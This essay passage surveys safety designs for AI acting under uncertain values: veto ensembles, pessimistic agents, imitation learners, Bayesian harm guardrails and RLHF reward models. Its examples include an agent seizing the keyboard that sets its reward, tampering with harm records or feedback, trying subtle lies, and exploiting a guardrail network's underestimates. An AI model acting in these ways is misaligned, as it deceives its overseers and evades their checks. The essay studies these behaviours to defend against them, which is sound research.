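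The condition also doesn't depend on whether a true utility function exists, since H is only a set of refusals. The woman who could not rank Lisbon against Oslo could still refuse a job that would keep her from ever seeing her family. The collector with circular preferences could refuse to let anyone burn her paintings. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's requirement that a whole set of utility functions agree is similar, but it still needs transitive preferences that satisfy independence.

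The models also don't need a common scale. Multiplying every score on u₃ by ten would change the averages, but the same plans would still score below doing nothing on u₃. A common scale matters only if the system later averages scores to choose among the plans that passed. When coverage holds, a bad choice of scale at that stage may make the system pass over a better plan, but it cannot make the system choose one the person would veto.

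Coverage alone is easy to achieve, because a single model that vetoes everything satisfies the condition, but that model also makes the system useless. Designers need an ensemble that covers H and still allows some worthwhile plans.

### Plans that the models cannot tell apart

That is impossible when the models lack the features that separate good plans from bad ones. Suppose the letting agency gives each of its hundred candidate functions a veto, and all of them depend only on rent and travel time. If a flat above a nightclub and a flat in a quiet side street have the same rent and travel time, every candidate gives them the same score, so the program can't reject the noisy flat without also rejecting the quiet one. Adding another thousand functions of rent and travel time would make no difference.

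The ensemble doesn't have to represent quiet itself. A model that vetoed every flat within 50 metres of a late-night bar would block the flat above the nightclub, even if its designer had been worried about litter rather than noise. This improves on requiring the true function to be one of the candidates. But some model must still respond to something that correlates with noise, and whether one does depends on what the designers put in the hypothesis space.

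Learning can also remove a model whose veto the person needs. The flat-hunter's past choices fit the model that gave noise no weight much better than the one that gave it too much. A system that kept only the models that fit her choices well would discard the second model, the only one that would have blocked the nightclub flat. The questions in the commenter's scheme can therefore weaken the protection that the vetoes provide, because each answer may eliminate a model that would have blocked a bad plan later.

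One remedy is to keep models that predict poorly if they are cautious in useful ways. A designer would then need a way to distinguish useful caution from error, and a record of past predictions cannot provide one.

### Searching for the plans that slip through

Nobody can confirm coverage by testing plans, because the condition applies to every plan the system might choose, including those nobody has thought of. Demski pointed out that robustness usually takes this form. A guarantee that must hold across a range of possibilities resembles a game against an opponent who picks the worst one.

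Testers can still estimate an upper limit on how often an ensemble fails. If they try 3,000 plans that people have vetoed and the ensemble blocks every one, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000 plans of that kind. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 such plans. Neither figure applies to new kinds of plans, which are the ones a powerful search is most likely to find.

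Several imperfect models can together reach a very low failure rate in principle. If five models each miss 10 per cent of bad plans and their mistakes are independent, only one bad plan in 100,000 will get past all five (0.1⁵). But a system that searches through a million bad plans would still find about ten that no model vetoes.

The danger from those ten bad plans depends on how the system chooses among the plans that pass. Suppose it also finds a million good plans, each model wrongly vetoes 5 per cent of them, and these mistakes are independent too. About 774,000 good plans then pass. If the system picked a passing plan at random, it would have roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of picking a bad one. If it picks the plan with the highest score, it may be almost certain to pick a bad one, provided the ten passed because the models greatly overrated them.

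More models reduce the number of bad plans that pass, but they block more good ones:

| Number of models | Bad plans expected to pass, out of a million | Good plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 95% |
| 5 | 10 | 77% |
| 7 | 0.1 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 60% |
| 20 | Practically none | 36% |

On these figures, adding models looks worthwhile, since each extra model offsets a tenfold increase in the number of bad plans searched and vetoes only a twentieth of the remaining good ones.

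The weak point is the assumption that the models' mistakes are independent. Models that learned from the same data, or from the same overseer's answers, will miss some of the same bad plans. Researchers have tested how much ensembles trained to score language model outputs share errors in this way. Suppose all five models miss the same 1 per cent of bad plans and err independently on the rest, so that each still misses 10 per cent overall. About 10,000 of the million bad plans now pass instead of ten, and the number would still be about 10,000 with 20 or 200 models.

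The commenter's backup, which vetoes anything unfamiliar, is the most promising answer to shared blind spots, because it can block a plan without identifying what is wrong with it. In the table of four plans, it would block the novel plan if it classified it as novel. It would also block a new medicine or a cheaper way to heat a house, and someone has to decide how different from past plans a plan must be to count as unfamiliar.

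### Too many vetoes

A designer who loses too many good plans could require two vetoes to block a plan. With five independent models and the same rates of error, about 98 per cent of good plans would then pass, but so would about 460 of the million bad ones, 46 times as many as under a strict veto. The guarantee would also need the stronger condition that each plan the person would veto is vetoed by at least two models. In the table, u₃ could no longer stop the extreme plan alone, so the person would be no better off than under the average.

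Strict vetoes also give a single bad model great power. Demski expects a sufficiently rich hypothesis space to contain some hypotheses that amount to agents with aims of their own. Such a hypothesis has little direct influence in a weighted average if its weight is tiny, but with a veto it could block every plan that didn't serve its aims.

If every plan is vetoed, the system takes its default action, which the coverage condition does not guarantee is safe. Suppose a program controls the heating in a care home on a freezing night. One model vetoes every setting that would exceed the fuel budget, and another vetoes every setting that would leave a bedroom cold. If no setting satisfies both models and the default is to switch the heating off, the vetoes lead to the outcome everyone would most want to avoid. Asking the manager is a better default only if she answers in time.

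Letting the models veto the default as well can leave the system with no permitted action. In the driverless car example, if one group's model vetoes every plan that sacrifices the pedestrians and the other group's model vetoes every plan that sacrifices the passengers, no plan passes and the car still hits somebody. To break the deadlock, a designer would have to decide which veto matters more, which requires the weights and common scale that vetoes were supposed to make unnecessary.

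A milder difficulty with comparing plans to the default is that the result depends on where a person starts. Suppose the career function and the family function of the woman with the job offers each veto any job they score below her present one. If she works in Oslo, the career function blocks every other job. If she works in Lisbon, the family function blocks Oslo and Leeds, and she can accept only the pay rise. Someone who cannot rank these jobs might not mind staying where she is. But a system that applied this rule to a whole society would preserve existing arrangements whenever at least one model preferred them to the alternative.

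Excess caution is therefore also harmful, and the person may never notice the harm. If the system blocks a good treatment for her illness, she may never learn that the treatment was available, whereas she can see the damage from a bad plan that the system carries out.

### Kedziora's theorem

The system also needs a way to choose among the plans that pass. Kedziora (2024) proved in *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles* that every method of combining models into a choice must sometimes give strange results. The proof builds on the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no way of combining people's rankings into a group ranking meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

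Kedziora assumes at least three options, models that could learn to rank them in any order, and a rule that doesn't simply follow one of the models. For some combination of scores, the ensemble must then do at least one of these things:

- fail to choose one option over another although every model scores it higher
- change its mind between two options although no model has reversed its ranking of them
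- change its choice when someone adds or removes an option that it would not have chosen.

The opening example is an ensemble that averages the scores of three decision trees, each of which sorts inputs into three classes. For one input, every tree gives class 1 a score of 0.40, while class 2 gets 0.34, 0.35 and 0.50. The averages are 0.400 and 0.397, so the ensemble picks class 1. For a second, similar input, the first tree's score for class 2 rises from 0.34 to 0.36, and its score for class 3 falls by the same amount. This tree still ranks class 1 first, and the other two trees' scores are unchanged. But the average for class 2 is now 0.403, so the ensemble picks class 2.

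The theorem doesn't cover rules that can choose nothing, so it doesn't apply to the step at which a veto ensemble may reject every plan. That step is stable in one useful way, since a blocked plan stays blocked unless at least one model withdraws its veto. The theorem does apply once three or more plans have passed, the models could rank them in any order, and the system must choose one. If the system averages the scores, it can switch from one plan to another as the trees did.

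A rule that keeps every plan unless a rival beats it on all the models avoids that problem but creates another. Given Oslo, Lisbon and the improved Lisbon offer, the rule drops only the original Lisbon offer, because the improved one beats it on both functions. If the employer withdraws the extra €500, the original Lisbon offer becomes acceptable again, because Oslo does not beat it on both. Kedziora's consistency condition would require the system to choose Oslo alone, since Oslo was chosen from the longer list and the original Lisbon offer was not.

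For a veto ensemble that satisfies coverage, this instability is a fairly small problem because the system only switches between plans the person would not refuse. It would matter more if someone could influence the system by adding options to its list. Kedziora also shows that the instability disappears as the data grow without limit if the models are "consistent", meaning that each would converge on the right answer. But this requires something close to the realizability assumption that vetoes were meant to replace.

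### What counts as the person's veto

The proof of the coverage condition takes H as given, but people may misunderstand a plan or be unable to judge it. Suppose H contains the plans that the person would actually refuse if the system described them to her. If a misleading description would get her to accept a plan, that plan is not in H, so no model has to veto it and the system can carry it out without breaking the guarantee.

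Demski raised this danger as "siren worlds", futures that look wonderful to anyone who inspects them but are terrible in ways the inspection does not reveal. The commenter replied that the system would probably have some candidate function that gives enormous negative utility to unrelieved suffering. That function would rate the same world higher without the suffering, so the system would have no reason to include the suffering. This reply works if one of the models represents the suffering as suffering, but it fails for harms that no model represents.

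H could instead contain whatever the person would refuse if she fully understood it. This gives a much more valuable guarantee, but it brings back the problem that different ways of informing her might lead to different refusals. The problem is smaller than it was for coherent extrapolated volition because her possible informed selves need to agree only about what to refuse, and they are more likely to agree about disasters than about the best use of her life. For example, a woman who would become an egoist after reading one book and an altruist after working in a hospital might refuse a plan to poison her town's water in either case.

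If her informed selves disagree, a cautious designer could put into H every plan that any of them would refuse. H would then be larger and harder to cover, and an ensemble that did cover it would block more of what she wants now. It might block both giving money to strangers, because her egoist self would object, and spending it on herself, because her altruist self would.

Some plans may be too complicated for anyone to judge. The commenter suggested that the system could then help its overseer become more intelligent. But that plan also needs clearance, and it could change which plans she refuses, much as the system in Carroll and colleagues' example changed Bob.

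The commenter accepted that people will not have time to reflect fully on their values before they build such a system. Two proposed responses were to let people correct the system's values later, and to aim first for good conditions for thinking about moral philosophy before designing an ideal world. Another comment under Demski's post recommended that the system preserve its ability to maximise any of the candidate functions later. If this were made a veto rule, each model could block plans that permanently rule out a high score on its own function. The flat-hunter's program could then take a flat for a month, but could not sign a ten-year lease while any model gave the flat a low score for noise.

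Such a rule makes it less urgent to know exactly what she would refuse, because she can change her mind after living in the flat. But it can protect only the utility functions that are among the candidates. If none of them depends on noise, no model will veto the ten-year lease. The system also can't rely on asking her whenever the models disagree, since she may be least sure in those cases. Her answer might then depend on how the system puts the question, as the students' preferences between bets depended on whether they were choosing or naming a price.

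## Cautious agents with proofs: what must still be in the hypothesis space

An ensemble of models with vetoes protects a person only if the coverage condition holds, and nobody can confirm that by testing plans. Several formal designs instead offer a proof that the true model will stay among the system's plausible models, and they let the system act alone only when all of those models allow the action. The true model may describe the environment, the person the system imitates, or how harm occurs, so it doesn't have to be a utility function.

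### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh described the simplest design in 2008 and called it "knows what it knows" learning. In its basic form, the learner has a finite list of hypotheses and treats each new case as follows:

1. It works out what every surviving hypothesis predicts.
2. If the predictions all agree, it gives that answer.
3. If they disagree, it says "I don't know", and someone tells it the right answer.
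4. It deletes every hypothesis that was wrong.

If a true hypothesis is on the list, the learner never makes a mistake, because step 4 never deletes that hypothesis and every answer has to agree with it. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses says it at most N − 1 times.

One of their examples is a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain troublemaker is present and a certain peacemaker is absent. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner outputs "I don't know" on at most 89 nights. A learner that followed the majority of its surviving hypotheses would make at most six mistakes, since each mistake would remove at least half of them. The cautious learner may need help far more often than the other learner would make mistakes, which is worthwhile only if mistakes do serious harm.

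Now suppose that two regulars, Carl and Dev, fight only with each other, so none of the 90 hypotheses is true. After one quiet evening with only Carl in the bar and another with only Dev, 72 hypotheses remain, and in each of them one of the other eight regulars causes the fights. The first time Carl and Dev are the only two there, all 72 predict a quiet evening, so the learner wrongly predicts one without hesitation.

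### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a cautious agent that collects rewards in an unknown environment. Its hypotheses are world-models, which predict what it will observe and how much reward it will get after each action. It also has a mentor, who may be a person, and a set of models of how the mentor behaves. At each step the agent does the following:

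1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight and keeps the likeliest, until together they hold more than a fraction β of the weight.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
3. It selects the policy for which this worst case is best.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act.
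5. It also lets the mentor act if its own worst case is zero.

In the long run the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of asking falls to zero. The safety theorem is about an event E that has never happened, such as a fatal accident. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model. The proof also uses a false model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Its prior weight is c times w. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two models. As long as the agent keeps the false model on its list, the worst case for causing E is zero reward, so the agent either does something else or lets the mentor decide.

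The agent therefore avoids the accident because of a false hypothesis. The true world-model must also be in the hypothesis space, because its weight rarely falls far below where it started, and the false model's weight stays in proportion to it. If the true model were missing, a third model might predict the observations better than the false one and displace it from the list.

Designers do not have to define the accident. Cohen and Hutter fill the hypothesis space with every world-model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory. If a computer can also recognise E within those limits, the space contains the protective model.

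Cohen gives a more intuitive case in a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020). An agent has one model in which its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and another in which it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that relied on the second model might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that kept both would expect little reward for doing so, because the operators would be unhappy.

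The level of pessimism, β, may have to be extreme. Suppose the true world-model has a prior weight of 0.01, the protective model has a thousandth of that, and the designers will accept a 1 per cent chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01, so the agent has to consider models that hold 99.99999 per cent of the weight. Letting the mentor act for a while first would raise the true model's weight, but the ratio between the two models would stay the same, since both predict everything the mentor does equally well. Even with the true model's weight near 1, the agent would need a β of about 0.99999.

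The theorem also covers only the action that completes an event. In another of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to prefer heads, so an observer will eventually become 99 per cent certain that the choices are not those of a fair coin. If the agent is very pessimistic, the theorem implies that the mentor will probably make the choice that finally convinces the observer, after the agent's choices have supplied most of the evidence. A real accident could happen in the same way, with the mentor taking an ordinary last step.

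### Imitating a person only as far as the models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, dispense with rewards as well. Their system only tries to act as a particular person would, and its hypotheses are models of how often she would take each action. It updates their weights whenever she acts, and decides what to do in four steps:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the likelier models.
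2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these leading models gives it.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the person to act.

Suppose a doctors' surgery wants a program to take over some of the calls handled by its receptionist, who refers each caller to a nurse, a doctor or a pharmacist. The program starts with four models of what she does with a certain kind of call, and α is 0.05.

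| Model | Weight | Nurse | Doctor | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest of A, B and C | | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Model C passes the test in step 1, because 0.09 is about 9 per cent of 0.99. Model D has only 1 per cent of the total and fails. The program therefore refers 20 per cent of these callers to the nurse and 40 per cent to the doctor, and asks the receptionist about the other 40 per cent. If her answers later eliminate model C, the lowest figures become 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and the program asks about only one call in ten.

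If model B is true, the program correctly never refers anyone to the pharmacist. But 56 per cent of callers now see the doctor instead of 40 per cent, because the receptionist also sends two in five of the calls she handles to the doctor. Small differences like this can build up. If the weights stay the same, the chance that ten callers in a row see the doctor rises from about 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. The program therefore closely resembles the receptionist only once it has learned enough to ask rarely.

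If model D is true, the receptionist would send every caller to the pharmacist, yet the program sends 60 per cent of them elsewhere without asking. Reducing α to 0.005 would add D to the list. No action would then have positive probability under all four models, so the program would ask about every call.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. For model B, this lower bound is 83 per cent. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, so the designers would have to estimate w. While the true model is on the list, the program never chooses an action by itself more often than the person would. If she would almost never cause some disaster, the program is unlikely to cause it either, although the proven limit on this risk falls very slowly as the disaster becomes rarer.

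Another theorem limits how much the program asks. If θ is the probability of asking about a given call, the expected sum of θ³ over all calls is at most

(number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³

For model B this comes to about 2.2 million, which would let the program go on asking about 40 per cent of calls for the first 34 million. The program did much better in a simulation. The person worked for a travel agency whose clients would leave if the restaurant recommendations they received stopped matching their tastes, and the program had about half a million models of her. A client made a request in about three eighths of the 32,768 time steps, and the program asked for help an average of 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

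But the true model was one of the half million. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this will often be unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person. They think it plausible that the program would still be safe if the best available approximation of her rarely caused disasters, but they do not prove this.

### A guardrail against harm

An AI system could also check the actions that another AI proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories of the world that are all consistent with the evidence. One of them is correct, but nobody knows which. Most of the theories could be wrong about an action's risk, but if the system always uses the highest estimate, it will never underestimate the risk given by the correct theory.

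Their guardrail keeps the leading theories by the same rule as the imitator. It rejects a proposed action if any of these theories gives a probability of harm above a threshold. Suppose three leading theories have weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and put the probability of harm at 0.001, 0.002 and 0.3. The weighted average is about 0.016, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action at a threshold of 0.02. The cautious guardrail would reject it because the third theory's estimate is above the threshold.

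If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate will be at least the true probability of harm for every action at every time. A simpler version uses only the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. It requires independent observations from a fixed source, and its guarantee begins only after enough of them. There is no general figure for how many are enough.

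Both guarantees require the true theory to be in the hypothesis space. If it is missing and the observations are independent, the weights concentrate on the theories that predict best, as in Berk's result. One of these might predict a drug's common effects perfectly but leave out a rare fatal one, and the guardrail would then allow the drug.

The true theory must also be right about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues compare it with a theory that predicts only when someone will record harm. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, but if a system tampers with the records, the new evidence will favour the wrong theory. Until then, a guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories under consideration, so it can block the first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

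Developers do not have to write a definition of harm, but they need a source of data about it, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. For the guardrail, the question is therefore whether there is a correct answer about which outcomes are harmful, which is narrower than whether there is a true utility function. People may well agree that poisoning a town's water is harmful. If they disagree about whether steering someone into a career harms her, it is unclear which theory of harm would be true.

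### The price in usefulness and computation

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. A payoff above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. The guardrail had 1,024 theories, one for each possible setting of the machine, and the true one was always among them.

With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Being 95 per cent sure of never underestimating the risk would require an α below 0.00005, and at values that low the agent did almost nothing. The experiment therefore gives little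 reason to prefer the cautious rule when all the theories are simple and the true one is available. The rule should help most when a few unlikely theories predict a much worse disaster than the rest, but this game did not test that case.

Cohen also does not know how useful the pessimistic agent would be at a level of pessimism that made it safe. In a comment on his post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that any method that ignores what people value could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other AI systems.

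Cohen also describes the agent as "definitely not tractable". It would have to weigh an infinite set of world-models and find the worst case for every policy. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights and search for cautious theories. The network would make errors, and an agent that proposed many actions might learn to find the ones whose risk the network underestimated.

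As a shortcut, Cohen suggested an adversary that looks for a simple world-model in which past observations make sense but the agent's plan turns out badly. *Safety cases for Pessimism* develops this into a training method. The adversary tries to learn a world-model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while still fitting the data almost as well as the best model does. The agent then trains inside this world-model.

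Suppose the training data contain many lies, and people noticed and punished all of them. The most likely world-model may predict punishment only for lies people can notice. But a model in which every lie leads to punishment fits the data equally well, and the adversary has a reason to choose it. The agent can try out subtle lies in this model during training and learn that they fail. The same argument applies to tampering with its feedback.

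This argument uses ordinary training instead of exact Bayesian weights, but it still requires that the adversary can represent and find the protective model. A network with no concept of lying might learn that certain phrases lead to punishment, and the agent would then avoid only those phrases. *Safety cases for Pessimism* also proposes training several "reporters" to report whether a diamond is still in a vault, and raising the alarm if any of them reports that it is gone. This works if at least one reporter gives the system's own information about the diamond, but if they all report what a person watching the camera would believe, they will all miss a theft that the camera doesn't reveal.

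An adversary with too much freedom could find a plausible disaster in any action, for example by adopting a model in which God punishes people for taking ferries on Tuesdays. *Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests being pessimistic only about certain questions, such as whether the agent is lying, and adding data that show ordinary actions to be safe. It also argues that an agent that did too little would fail gracefully. That is true of a research assistant, but less so of a program that controls the heating in a care home, where doing too little could harm the residents.

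### Choosing a rule when the utility function is unknown

Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, assume that a person has a utility function but not that it belongs to any particular class. It can be any function that scores each decision in each situation between 0 and 1. The designer fixes a set of decision rules in advance, and the system looks for the best rule in that set. None of the rules has to be right in every situation.

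Suppose a car can use one of two rules to recognise roadside objects. The first misreads stop signs and the second misreads postboxes. Stop signs and postboxes each make up a third of the objects the car sees, so both rules are right two thirds of the time. If misreading a stop sign carries a loss of 0.9 and misreading a postbox a loss of 0.1, the first rule has an average loss of 0.3 and the second about 0.03. The system would not learn this difference from being shown the right answer for every object, or from people comparing two readings of the same object.

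The system has to ask about several situations together, such as whether it would be better to get the stop sign right and the postbox wrong or the reverse. Bhatia and colleagues let it compare two sets of decisions in k situations at once. It uses the answers to estimate utilities only for the situations in its sample, then picks the rule with the highest estimated total. It never has to guess the person's utility function everywhere. If the answers are free of error, its loss compared with the best available rule is at most

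(a term for how varied the rules are) + (a constant/k) × (the best rule's error rate in the sample)

Here the best rule's error rate is how often it departs from the best decision. If the set contains a rule that makes no errors, the second term disappears. Otherwise k has to be large for an accurate result, and people may find it very hard to compare dozens of decisions at once. The students were inconsistent even when comparing two bets, choosing one but putting a higher price on the other.

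The result shows that a system can choose well on average, in situations like those in the sample, without having the true utility function among its hypotheses. It does not protect against a rare disaster or a plan unlike anything the person has compared, and it assumes that the utilities of separate decisions add up.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, weakens the assumption about the environment. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of these ordinary hypotheses, and it is true if any member of the set is true. It can therefore describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. For each infra-Bayesian hypothesis, the agent considers the worst case in the set.

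The commuter could use the hypothesis that the bus is always punctual in summer and that anything may happen in winter. Suppose a punctual bus is worth 10 to her, a late one 0 and walking 6. In summer she takes the bus. In winter the worst case is a late bus every day, so she walks. Her hypothesis is true however complicated the winter timetable is, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would need a hypothesis that also described the winter correctly.

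If some hypothesis in the space is true and the agent can recover from its early mistakes, the agent can learn to do about as well in the long run as that hypothesis guarantees. The space therefore needs only a partial description that is true, but the description also has to be informative. A hypothesis on which anything may happen at any time would always be true, but it would guarantee the commuter only the 6 points a day she gets from walking. If the bus is in fact punctual on 90 per cent of winter days, taking it is worth 9 points on average, so she loses 3 points a day by walking.

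Her values of 10, 0 and 6 are fixed from the start, so this approach does not by itself help a system that is missing a person's utility function. One could apply the same idea to preferences by using hypotheses that state only some of what a person wants. The flat-hunter's program could then have a true hypothesis that she dislikes noise, without specifying how much extra rent she would pay to avoid it, though somebody would still have to include noise in the hypothesis space.

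### Asking for help without a model of the world

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use no prior over world-models. In each round, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Some actions carry a risk of catastrophe, and the agent never observes how large that risk is. Plaut and colleagues assume that experience carries over between similar situations. If two situations are a distance d apart, doing in one what the mentor would do in the other adds at most L · d to the risk, for some fixed number L.

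This assumption is not enough. They prove that any agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking fraction of rounds can face an environment where it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and lets the right action differ between them. The agent has not asked about most sections, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over many rounds a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

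Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A driver who brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance has such a policy, as long as the obstacles' distances vary reasonably smoothly. The agent then works as follows:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight according to how well it has matched the mentor's answers.
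2. In a few randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor and updates the weights.
3. In other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action it recommends.
4. It takes that action if the mentor has chosen it in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks.

As the run gets longer, both the total extra risk of catastrophe and the fraction of rounds in which the agent asks approach zero. The agent's hypotheses don't have to describe the environment or the person's utility function, but the mentor's policy has to be in the known class. If the driver also brakes for reasons that no policy in the class can express, the theorem doesn't apply.

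The agent may need help for a very long time. If n numbers describe a situation, the theorem's limit on the number of questions in T rounds grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants, the limit for a million rounds is 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. Its "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why such an agent needs help. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low, and the agent can't find out which is which without trying one. With a mentor, and with similar assumptions about the mentor's policy, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first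 such proof for an unlimited number of situations with no chance to start again. The guarantee improves slowly here too. With ten numbers to describe a situation, halving the limit on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

Matching the mentor is useful only if the mentor is good. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no available mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task. Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent could do better than its mentor and approach the best possible reward, provided the mentor took only safe actions and had some chance of taking the best one. But her proof assumed a finite number of situations and a finite list of hypotheses that included the true environment.

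## Reward models for language models: one function or several

Few of the cautious agents in these proofs have run outside small simulations, but developers already train language models on people's preferences. The standard method gives each answer a single score that is supposed to hold for everyone, so using it raises the question of whether one function describes what people want.

### One score for every rater

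In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In a simpler variant, best-of-n sampling, the developer leaves the language model unchanged, has it write n answers, and keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model.

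Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual formula for linking scores to choices in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers,

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann model of random errors for two options, so when one answer scores one point higher than the other, raters should pick it about 73 per cent of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

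The formula has no term for the rater, so the model can only treat disagreement between raters as noise. The formula also makes some comparisons determine others. If 73 per cent of raters prefer A to B and 73 per cent prefer B to C, then A leads C by two points, and 88 per cent should prefer A to C.

### Majorities that form a circle

Suppose three raters rank three answers as follows.

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
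|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | A | B | C |
| Jonas | B | C | A |
| Kemi | C | A | B |

Ines and Kemi prefer answer A to B, Ines and Jonas prefer B to C, and Jonas and Kemi prefer C to A. A score r that agreed with every majority would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on each pair, although the raters split two to one. Each rater has a consistent ranking that a utility function could represent, and the cycle appears only when the developer pools their votes.

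*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, some score agrees with the majority preference between every pair of answers exactly when those preferences contain no circle. With three answers, about 6 per cent of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings produce a circle. If at least three raters draw their rankings independently, and no answer is too much more popular than the others, the probability of a circle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. A language model can write a vast number of answers to any prompt, so Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

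That conclusion is correct about a perfect fit, but an imperfect fit may do little harm in practice. The theorem assumes random rankings and does not measure how often real raters produce circles. One circle among thousands of answers rules out a perfect score, but if the answers in it are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one the system gives. A circle is also harmless when some other answer beats every answer in it. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a circle and a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 per cent of the vote. However, they prove that under similar assumptions such a winner also becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With three raters, having a hundred times as many answers makes a winner about a tenth as likely.

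Their preferred alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, predicts the vote between each pair of answers without giving either a score. It then trains a language model to win as many votes as possible against the strongest rival. For Ines, Jonas and Kemi, the trained model would give each of the three answers a third of the time.

### How much raters disagree

Human raters often disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75 per cent. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues) reports the average share of raters who sided with the majority in three datasets of human judgements: 63 per cent in MultiPref, 74 per cent in HelpSteer2 and 84 per cent in a set of summaries of Reddit posts.

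Small panels make these figures hard to interpret. If four raters each chose an answer by tossing a coin, on average 69 per cent of their votes would go to the same answer, which is a higher share than MultiPref's four raters reached. Raters may disagree because they value different things, because some of them are careless or because the two answers are about equally good. The Bradley-Terry formula handles the last two cases reasonably well. If raters value different things, a developer needs to know whose values the single score reflects.

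### What one model learns from a divided population

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) analyzes direct preference optimization, a common method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper shows that with unlimited data, the method ranks answers by their Borda count, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. The same reasoning applies to reward models.

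In one of their examples, three equally large groups have different tastes in summaries.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Two groups have strong and opposite preferences, and the third slightly prefers the medium summary. If each group chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons against each of the others. A single reward model therefore ranks it first, although it has the lowest average score.

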